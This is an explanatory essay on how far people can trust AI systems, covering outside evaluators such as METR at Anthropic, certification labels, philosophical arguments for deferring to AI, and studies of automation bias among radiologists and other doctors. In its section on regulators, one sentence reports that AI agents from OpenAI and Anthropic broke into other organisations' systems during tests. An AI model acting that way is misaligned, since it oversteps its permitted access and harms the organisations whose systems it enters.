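Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators are meant to see that information and give the public their conclusions.

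By then METR staff were already working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they spent over eleven weeks there between August and October, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that its models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

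The width of that range isn't necessarily METR's fault. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because the science of losing control of AI is so new. Companies don't make standardised claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute. They report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Even a competent AI evaluator often has no equivalent of the accounting rules that an accountant checks a company's books against, and so can offer only an informed judgement.

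Access revealed uncertainty that outsiders couldn't have seen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement wasn't clearly false, but it would have left readers more certain than the company was.

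METR's independence is more disputed. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it got free use of the company's models for the work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it.

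Gyges seems right about authority, since a bank can't send away a government examiner but Anthropic can end METR's access. METR wouldn't lose fees if that happened, which gives it more freedom than a paid auditor. But it would lose the access that makes its reports worth reading, so it still has some reason to avoid offending the company.

There is a little evidence about whether METR would report bad news. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This was an awkward finding to report about its host. The finding that progress had sped up was less awkward, because Anthropic's chief executive had already been warning about it. Neither finding shows what would happen if METR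 found something that could stop a profitable release.

### Vetoes, redactions and delays

If a company can veto an inspector's report, readers can't tell whether silence means the inspector found nothing. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, under terms quoted by the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the content.

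The assessment of the research speed-up gave Anthropic broader rights. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

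A lay reader loses little directly from such redactions, since she would have taken METR's word for the conclusion anyway. Other experts lose much more because they can't check the evidence, and the lay reader was relying on them to catch METR's mistakes. In late November 2026 the chair of a committee of British MPs wrote to Anthropic about the report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that it couldn't give the committee the unredacted version or the missing information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The regress therefore currently stops at METR, and even a parliamentary committee can't take it further.

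Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, because faster progress at rival companies could be dangerous. But a company can keep evidence from competitors and still show it to other inspectors. A government institute or a second evaluator could review the same material under the same duty of confidentiality and say whether it reached the same conclusion.

The right to disclose redactions is valuable even when the redacted content stays secret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. A reader who compares that statement with the one from November knows to put more weight on the evidence in the earlier report. Without such statements, the two reports might look equally complete.

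OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, and in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The assessors can refuse to delay, but may find it hard to do so because OpenAI controls their access.

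The harm from a delay depends on what happens in the meantime. If a clinic screens 1,000 women a month, a two-month delay in reporting a fault in its mammogram tool means 2,000 more scans with the faulty tool. For a chatbot that its developer replaces every few months, a delayed report might describe a model that hardly anyone still uses. An assessor also can't report a fault in anything that the agreed scope didn't permit it to examine. Having four assessors could help if their scopes overlap enough for one to notice what another missed.

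### Paid auditors and public regulators

Anthropic also pays for some of its inspections. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a plan for the consulting firm Accenture to test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

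Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be a better source of funding but that neither exists yet. A month later, it said that an evaluator needs to be independent, including financially, of the company it evaluates. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on this contract. But it also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and a damning report on a model it had installed for clients would hurt its own business.

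Reuters reported in December 2026 that six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as part of voluntary commitments to the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check. Companies that choose their own auditors can also favour lenient ones, unless the standards prevent it. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that people already question the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

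The European Commission has powers that none of these evaluators have. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't pay the Commission and can't dismiss it. This is close to what Knowles and Richards wanted, since the Commission has authority over companies whether or not they volunteer.

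Even with its authority, the Commission may not find much, because it has to obtain technical evidence from companies that understand their models far better than it does, and no settled methods exist for some of the questions it might ask. Its reach is also uncertain. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think an exemption for research puts tests inside the laboratories beyond the Act. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. METR can see more of what happens inside Anthropic but can't compel the company to do anything. A regulator that could send METR's staff in, and protect them if the company objected, would have both METR's access and the Commission's authority.

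### What labels do to trust

Hardly any patients will read an inspector's report. They are more likely to see a label on the clinic's door or in its app. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about such labels. In the survey, labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it in both low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios, with a larger effect when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection but would do less to ease worries about how well a system performs.

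That study asked about scenarios and didn't compare good systems with bad ones, so it can't show whether labels raise trust only in systems that deserve it. Lay people probably couldn't tell the two apart by the label, because a label, like a polished interface, can look the same on a good system and a bad one. Whether their trust follows quality depends on whether the certifier labels only good systems.

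A certificate can mislead the public when the certifier does little checking. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of its kind, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little to verify that sites deserved the seal, and untrustworthy sites had more to gain from looking respectable. Users would have done better to treat the seal as a warning. The study is old and concerns websites, but AI companies would have the same incentive if they could buy a certificate without much scrutiny.

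An experiment could test labels by giving people a good or a bad version of a system, with a label from a strict certifier, a label from a lax one, or no label. If participants were also told how each certifier worked, the experiment would show whether lay people can use that information. Knowles and Richards assume that they can to some extent, since they advise companies to emphasise how rigorous the certification was and warn against the spread of labels that companies award themselves.

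### When an AI system checks a human adviser

AI systems can also be the inspectors. A patient might never use an AI system herself but depend on a radiologist whose readings it checks. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied how people in this position divide their trust in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*.

The 157 participants played students choosing courses with a human adviser, in a simulation made of screenshots and messages. For some, nothing went wrong. For others, the student picked a course that broke the rules and the adviser missed it at first. The mistake was then found in one of three ways: the adviser looked in a rule book, the adviser asked an AI assistant to check, or the assistant, which was monitoring the conversation, flagged it automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule but could not check it independently.

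The adviser's mistake reduced trust in the adviser on every measure, including ratings of honesty and goodwill. It also made participants less willing to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Arrangement | No mistake | Mistake | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| Adviser asks the AI to check | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI monitors automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

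The fall looks much smaller with automatic monitoring, but the differences between the arrangements weren't statistically significant. With only 22 to 29 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Participants who had watched the AI assistant correct the adviser's mistake did not trust the assistant significantly more than those who had seen it with nothing to correct. Trust in the adviser and assistant as a team fell on two of three measures. Kim and colleagues interpret this to mean that the correction shows both that the process can recover from a mistake and that the adviser needed correcting.

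The loss of trust in the adviser was at least partly reasonable, since missing a broken rule makes an adviser worse at the job. Participants' unchanged view of the assistant is harder to judge. The assistant was equally good in every group that had one, so on the causal test there was no change in quality for their trust to respond to. They had seen it succeed once, which is some evidence that it was good, but they saw no reasons for its correction and never saw it fail. An assistant that sometimes raised false alarms might have affected trust differently.

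Knowles and Richards recommend that institutions publicise the harmful systems they catch, to show people that the checks work. In the experiment, a successful check didn't make the checker look better, and the person it corrected still looked worse than one who had made no mistake. But participants saw only one low-stakes mistake, and people might come to value an inspector that catches many over several years.

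The experiment also had no group in which the mistake went unnoticed. If the smaller fall in trust shown in the table is real, automatic monitoring may help an adviser whose mistakes will come out anyway. But advisers, hospitals and AI companies whose mistakes would otherwise stay hidden lose trust by accepting a checker, which is a reason not to leave the decision about inspection to them.

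## When a person should defer to an AI system

A patient may have good evidence that a diagnostic tool is accurate, from its record or from an inspector she trusts, and still not know what to believe when it contradicts her doctor. She could adopt the tool's answer and let it replace all her other reasons, which philosophers call preemption. On the rival total evidence view, the tool's answer is one reason, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with the rest. (This is a question about what people should do. In experiments they often follow wrong advice and reject right advice.)

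### The track-record argument

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, devised the best-known argument for preemption to explain political authority, and Linda Zagzebski later applied it to belief. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls it the Track Record Argument. In steps:

1. In some range of cases, an authority is right more often than a certain person.
2. The person has no other information about which of them is right in a particular case.
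3. If the person weighs the authority's view against their own, they will sometimes still side with themselves.
4. When they do, they will be wrong more often than the authority.
5. So they would get more answers right by always following the authority.
6. People should form beliefs in whatever way gets the most answers right.
7. So the authority's view should replace the person's own reasons.

A person can replace a reason and still remember it. Zagzebski's example is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows they are in a hurry but doesn't weigh that against the law.

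Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, and the subject has to predict the next colour. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange considers the same argument for deferring to AI systems that reliably outperform their users. The argument looks even more attractive for AI because software doesn't get tired and can improve faster than a doctor can gain experience. Lange adds that AI works without social or economic pressures. That may be true of the software, but the companies that train it face many such pressures.

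Duede, a philosopher of science, rejects the first premise for deep learning, the method behind most current AI. He argues that past performance alone, whether the model's own or that of deep learning in general, can't justify believing that such a model is reliable. This seems too strong where people keep checking new cases. Biologists rely on AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because researchers have compared its predictions with measured shapes, even though nobody can fully explain how the model makes those predictions. Duede's doubt is more convincing when a clinic buys a new scanner, since a model's record on images from the old scanner may not apply to images from the new one.

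### A disagreement in numbers

Suppose a clinic uses a tool to classify suspicious lumps on scans as malignant or benign. Half the lumps are malignant, and the tool correctly classifies 90% of each kind. A medical student looking at the same scans correctly classifies 55% of each kind, and the student's mistakes are independent of the tool's.

Out of 1,000 scans, the tool is right and the student wrong on 405 (90% × 45%). The student is right and the tool wrong on 55 (10% × 55%). They disagree on these 460 scans, and the tool is right on 405 of them, or 88%. The same calculation for two more skilled people gives:

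| Who disagrees with the tool | How often they are right | Only the tool is right | Only the person is right | Chance that the tool is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student | 55% | 405 | 55 | 88% |
| Radiologist | 85% | 135 | 85 | 61% |
| Specialist, on scans like this one | 95% | 45 | 95 | 32% |

When a person and an AI tool disagree and only two answers are possible, the more accurate of them is more likely to be right. The radiologist's general skill, though very good, is therefore no reason to override a slightly better tool. The specialist should override it, because knowledge of this particular case makes the specialist's answer 68% likely to be correct. The specialist might know, for example, that a surgeon once removed a harmless lump from the same spot, and recognise the scar, which can look like cancer on a scan.

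The specialist's confidence has to be justified. If specialists who feel 95% sure are right only 80% of the time, the tool's answer is 69% likely to be correct when the two disagree. The tool's accuracy must also be its accuracy on cases like this one. Some scans make a specialist confident because they are easy, and the tool might be right on 98% of those, which makes its answer 72% likely to be correct. If the tool is right on only 70% of scans with scars, the specialist's answer on such a scan is 89% likely to be correct.

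The figures also show how much the case for preemption depends on Raz's second premise. The radiologist disagrees with the tool on 220 of the 1,000 scans. Always following the tool gets 900 scans right. If the radiologist overrode it on 60 of the 220, chosen at random, the expected total would fall to about 886. But a radiologist who could tell which disagreements to act on, and was right in 40 of the 60, would get 920 right. Weighing gives better results than preemption whenever more than half of a person's overrides are correct, and Raz's premise assumes that the person has no information that would make this possible.

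Sometimes a person should believe an AI system's answer but not act on it. If the radiologist judges a lump malignant and the tool classifies it as benign, the tool is probably right, but there is still a 39% chance of cancer. The radiologist should think the lump is probably benign but still order a biopsy.

### When the tool and the radiologist share errors

Radiologists usually label the scans that such a tool learns from, so the tool and the radiologist will probably make some of the same mistakes. This table keeps their accuracy at 90% and 85% and changes only the number of scans, out of 1,000, that both get wrong:

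| Both wrong | They disagree on | Tool is right when they disagree | Both are right when they agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 (independent errors) | 220 | 61% | 98% |
| 50 | 150 | 67% | 94% |
| 80 | 90 | 78% | 91% |

Shared errors strengthen the radiologist's case for following the tool when the two disagree. If the tool makes 100 mistakes and the radiologist also makes 80 of them, the radiologist can catch only the other 20, while the tool avoids 70 other mistakes that the radiologist makes. The specialist is more accurate than the tool on the case at hand, so shared errors would strengthen the specialist's case for overriding it.

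As with the tenant's two chatbots, agreement between the radiologist and the AI system becomes less reassuring as they share more mistakes. The radiologist also can't find the shared mistakes by checking disagreements, because the two agree on those scans. Finding them takes a biopsy or someone who makes different mistakes.

### Objections to preemption

A user can have information that an authority lacks, as the patient with the scar does. This is an objection to the premise that the person knows nothing else about the case. Lange thinks AI makes the problem worse, because users who see how often a system is right may assume its output already accounts for their own reasons. They may then defer uncritically, even on points the system had no information about.

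Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower version of preemption in which people can rationally disagree with an authority, but only in a limited range of cases. Lackey proposes other exceptions. For example, she says that people who follow an authority unless they are certain it is wrong would do better than the rats. That depends on how reliable their certainty is, so the policy would help the specialist but hurt a student who often felt certain and was usually wrong.

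The worry about entrenchment concerns the first premise, that the authority is right more often. People have to judge this for themselves, and they can be badly mistaken. Zagzebski requires only that they judge conscientiously, using their faculties as well as they can. Lackey points out that a woman raised among white supremacists could conscientiously conclude that the group's leaders were her best guides, because the group taught her the beliefs she judges them by. Preemption would make it rational for her to accept their teaching, and she would set aside the evidence that might have changed her mind.

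Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can show that someone isn't an authority after all. If a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, the patient can trust the doctor less than her own belief that the dose is too high. But she needs background knowledge to see that the advice is absurd, and Lackey objects that preemption bars her from using it. If the rule is to follow authorities unless there is strong evidence against their authority, people who favor weighing the evidence instead of preemption can accept it too.

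A patient with a lump could first weigh evidence about whether an AI tool is reliable, and then let its answer replace her own reasons about the lump. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) identifies a tension between these steps, since a person uses evidence to choose an authority but then believes what it says because of its authority. The steps are hard to keep separate when the answer is strange, because a strange answer is evidence about the tool's reliability as well as the lump.

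Lange argues that entrenchment is worse with AI, partly because AI systems can control what their users see. He also says that AI systems don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that can reveal an unreliable human expert. The second point is out of date for chatbots, many of which hedge or display text expressing self-doubt. But such text may have little to do with how the system reached its answer, so it is a poorer sign of unreliability than a human expert's hesitation.

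Other critics object that preemption makes people give up their own grounds for belief. They reject the argument's last step, which goes from always following an authority to replacing one's own reasons with its view. Lackey notes that a person could be right just as often by keeping those reasons and letting the authority outweigh them every time. Someone who properly weighed the green light's 75% chance would always choose green, as the rats do.

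People who keep their own reasons can be more confident when an AI system agrees with them. A radiologist who has judged a lump benign and then sees the tool classify it as benign should be 98% sure if their errors are independent. If the tool's answer replaced the radiologist's reasons, the radiologist would be only 90% sure. Defenders of preemption answer that an authority has often considered the same reasons already, so adding one's own would count them twice. The table on shared errors suggests that both views are partly right, since agreement justifies extra confidence, but less of it as the errors overlap more.

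Losing one's own reasons also matters if the authority later proves unreliable. Zagzebski would say that the person still has their old reasons and can return to them. Lackey replies that someone who always defers has no need to look for new evidence or think the matter through, and so may have little to fall back on. In Lange's example, a doctor accepts an AI diagnosis without knowing which features it depended on, and so gives up their own reasons without gaining new ones.

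### Experts as advisers

Lackey would rather treat every expert as an adviser, whose word is evidence to weigh. An adviser must be able to answer questions. In one of her examples, an oncologist who hasn't seen the test results tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on a competent colleague's word. The oncologist may know that the diagnosis is correct, but Lackey thinks the oncologist isn't in a position to assert it as an expert, because she couldn't answer the patient's questions about it. A radiologist who only passes on an AI tool's classification is in the same position.

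Lackey also argues that when experts disagree, lay people can recognise a good adviser by how clearly the adviser explains and how well they listen. This is risky advice for choosing between chatbots, because a chatbot can explain a wrong answer as clearly and patiently as a right one.

### Lange's conditions for withholding deference

Lange proposes a total evidence view for AI. A user should by default defer strongly to a system with a well-established advantage, but should withhold or reconsider that deference if any of these conditions holds:

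- The question is outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

If none of these conditions holds, the user defers. In ordinary cases the view therefore leads to the same answers as preemption, although the user still considers their own reasons. The conditions leave some disagreements unsettled. A radiologist who has looked at the same scan as the tool has no new evidence, but might still count as a comparably reliable authority. Lange doesn't say whether the radiologist's 85% accuracy is comparable to the tool's 90%. If it is, the radiologist should reconsider, and will find that the tool is still 61% likely to be right. The conditions seem best read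 as reasons to reconsider, after which the user may still defer.

Lange expects this to help experts keep their skills, since they have to watch for signs that the system is wrong. He also thinks it gives a reason for human control that doesn't depend on moral or political values, because somebody has to notice those signs. Both benefits depend on the user being able to notice the signs, which a lay user often can't.

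A patient could sometimes tell that her case fell outside a tool's domain if the vendor published clear limits. If the vendor disclosed that developers had tested the tool only on women over fifty, a woman of thirty-eight would know to ask whether it suited her. But she still wouldn't know whether her breast tissue resembled the tissue in the test scans. A general-purpose chatbot may have no stated domain to compare her question with.

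Repeated errors are even harder for a patient to detect than single ones, because she sees only one result and a bias appears only across many. The radiologist may see enough results to notice the bias, but the patient would have to hear about it from the clinic or a journalist.

A person can find a conflicting authority by getting a second opinion, but then she has to decide whether the second source is about as reliable as the first. This is again the problem of choosing between experts, and she has little except Goldman's indirect cues to help her decide.

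A lay user is most likely to have a good reason not to defer when she has evidence the tool lacked. She knows things about her own life that no scan contains, such as an old operation. If the tool was given only the image, she can be fairly sure that it didn't take the operation into account. With a chatbot, she could describe the operation and ask again, as Lange suggests. A changed answer might mean that the operation matters medically, or that the chatbot's answer shifted toward what she seemed to want, so she should mention the operation without hinting at the answer she hopes for. Even then, she would know only that the operation is relevant, and would need the specialist to say how relevant.

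Lange concedes that few current AI systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to tell when they should not defer to it. He thinks some medical imaging tools come close. Models have improved greatly since he wrote, but a more accurate model can still lack continuing checks on its reliability.

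A user may still benefit from following a system that falls short of this standard. Suppose a chatbot answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a user answers 55% correctly. If their errors are independent, the chatbot is about 66% likely to be right when they disagree. That hardly makes it an authority, but its answer is the best the user has unless she can ask someone else. This comparison is difficult in practice because users rarely know either percentage.

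### Whether AI can be an authority

Raz and Zagzebski were writing about people, and philosophers disagree about whether AI can have this kind of authority. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini deny that AI systems can be experts and argue that a system's high accuracy does not oblige people to rely on its predictions. They think that such obligations, and trust itself, properly apply to the hybrid of a person and a system. According to a summary from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich, they allow AI only weak authority in certain contexts.

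Rico Hauswald defends the idea that AI systems can be authorities by revising the definition of authority. According to Bell's master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), Hauswald reasons that people already defer to things that have no beliefs and don't testify. Hauswald therefore counts anything as an authority if it indicates the truth strongly enough that a person should believe what it indicates. Bell objects that this definition would make tree rings authorities on the age of trees, and so reduces authority to mere reliability.

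Bell would keep the definition as it is and reason about AI as if it were a human witness wherever the two are alike in relevant ways. For example, choosing between two chatbots is like choosing between two experts, because a record of correct answers is a good sign in both cases for the same reason. The comparison would fail for a question about sincerity, which Bell lists among the human traits that AI lacks.

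The tree rings are a weaker objection if the only question is what to believe, because anyone who wants to know a tree's age should rely on its rings, whether or not we call them an authority. The calculations above would also come out the same for a tool, a doctor or a coin that had been right remarkably often. But the word "authority" usually implies more than that a source should be believed, and much of the dispute is about what else it implies.

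Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that lay people act reasonably when they defer to doctors and engineers whose reasoning they can't follow. She suggests that they could treat some opaque AI systems the same way, if people can establish the systems' trustworthiness by other means. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, Opacity, and Trust in AI Systems*, criticizes this kind of analogy, denying that the same blind trust in experts and AI systems is justified just because both may be black boxes to a lay person. Majszak and Sartori reply that the analogy is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that AI is an expert, and they argue that Boisseau's objections to it fail.

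A doctor's reasoning is a black box to the patient but not to other doctors, whereas Ross accepts that nobody may understand how a very complex model uses its data. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) treats dependence on a human expert as acceptable because somebody in the community has the understanding, and others can question that person. If no human understands an AI system's output, the community has a gap in its knowledge. This matters most in science, where understanding is part of the aim. A patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, but she benefits indirectly when a second doctor can find a flaw in the first one's reasoning.

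Some philosophers think whether a person should defer to an AI system depends on responsibility. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models can't be authorities if they can't take responsibility. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the similar idea that people can trust only agents who take responsibility for their choices. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, go further and claim that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

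That seems too demanding as a rule about belief. A thermometer that reads 40°C gives a parent good reason to think a child has a fever, even if its manufacturer has gone out of business. Sparrow and colleagues could answer that the parent trusts the reading because people once vouched for thermometers by testing them and agreeing on what the numbers mean. For a diagnostic tool, those people might be the vendor, the clinic or the radiologist who signs the report. If all of them disclaim responsibility, the tool may be just as accurate, but the patient has less reason to think anyone checked.

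## How well experts and lay users calibrate their reliance

A person who disagrees with an AI system does best by following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Experiments measure how often people do this. Typically, a participant answers a question, sees a system's advice and then gives a final answer. The researchers know the correct answers and often make some of the advice wrong on purpose.

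People over-rely on a system when they follow its wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice. A general change in attitude, such as more scepticism, tends to reduce one and increase the other. Reliance is well calibrated when people follow correct advice much more often than wrong advice.

### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

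weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance that a lump is malignant at 40%, a tool puts it at 80%, and the radiologist settles on 52%. The radiologist has moved 12 of the 40 points towards the tool's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 0.3. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it fully gives 1. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people typically move 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's advice, although they would usually be more accurate if they moved halfway.

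The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula. A weight of 0.3 is too low if the lump is malignant and too high if it is benign, and an average over many cases hides both errors. Imagine two radiologists who each disagree with a tool on 100 scans. The tool is right on 60 of them, and each radiologist follows it on 50:

| | Follows the tool when it is right | Follows the tool when it is wrong | Right in the end |
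| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist A | 45 of 60 | 5 of 40 | 80 of 100 |
| Radiologist B | 20 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 30 of 100 |

Two people can rely on a tool equally often even if only one of them uses any judgement about when to follow it. Newer studies therefore report two separate rates: the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice, and the share of right first answers that they keep after wrong advice. Both are needed, since someone who always followed the tool would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

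### Forecasters who discounted advice

Logg and colleagues found that lay people tend to trust algorithms, though psychologists had long believed the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. In another experiment, 66% of participants chose to stake their bonus on an algorithm's estimate instead of their own.

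The last experiment compared 301 online workers with 70 professionals in US national security. Both groups estimated the same person's weight and the probability of three events: strong sales of Tesla cars, sanctions over a cyber attack, and Britain's formal notice that it would leave the European Union. The lay people relied more on advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's, while the professionals relied little on any advice. The professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's when the advice had the algorithm label, and about equally accurate when it had the human label.

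The algorithmic advice in Logg and colleagues' study wasn't very good, although the study became a well-known example of experts hurting their own accuracy by ignoring algorithms. Forecasts were scored by their squared error, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. The advice scored 0.08 on the Tesla question and 0.42 on the Britain question, but 1.55 on the sanctions question, because it gave a 12% chance to something that happened two days before the deadline. Its average was 0.68, worse than the 0.5 that someone would score by answering 50% to every question. Giving the advice some weight could still have helped, since a blend of two imperfect forecasts can beat both, but three questions are too few to show that experts generally lose accuracy by discounting advice.

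The professionals' expertise also did not closely match the task. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often they made forecasts at work at 3.7 on average, and car sales and body weight have little to do with national security.

Lay people preferred algorithms but still relied on them too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, some received an estimate from one randomly chosen person and others received an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people. Participants gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. Logg and colleagues put the ideal weights at 0.5 and 1, so participants gave the algorithm more weight than the person but fell further short of the ideal.

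### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions, even over contrary evidence. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by having 27 radiologists assign 50 mammograms to the standard categories that guide a doctor's next step. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

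| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study. In it, Dratsch says it is surprising that even the very experienced radiologists did so much worse.

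However, the table compares different mammograms, and nobody read any of them without AI, so the study can't show how many the radiologists would have got wrong anyway. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the run of ten correct suggestions served to make the system credible, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that experienced radiologists can follow bad advice, but it doesn't reliably show how often they do so at work.

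*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares readings of the same scans with and without AI. Its nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries, and on some scans the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced ones it stayed at 19. More experienced readers seem to have been less swayed by the AI's false marks, though the sample was very small.

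An even smaller study had a more extreme result. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to judge from case notes whether children had autism, with help from a tool on half the cases. When the tool was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%, but these percentages are based on only about ten decisions in total. The fully trained clinicians were also right less often when the tool was right (56%) than when it was wrong, which is unlikely to be true in general.

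People can also rely too much on an AI system when it flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Checking the AI's prompts for mistakes would not prevent this error, because there is no prompt to check.

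Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a response to advice from any source. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

### Doctors who answered first

Two studies from 2025 recorded doctors' own answers before showing them AI advice, so it is possible to count both kinds of error. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students. Participants classified each ear as normal, infected, or having fluid behind the eardrum. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities from a made-up AI system that favoured the right diagnosis for 18 of the 21.

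In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The dermatologists then saw an AI rating for each lesion and could revise their own. The researchers had made the AI rating wrong for five of the lesions.

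| | Eardrums | Skin lesions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor wrong at first, AI right: doctor switched to the right answer | 784 of 1,530 (51%) | 139 of 1,384 (10%) |
| Doctor right at first, AI wrong: doctor switched to a wrong answer | 174 of 322 (54%) | 82 of 569 (14%) |
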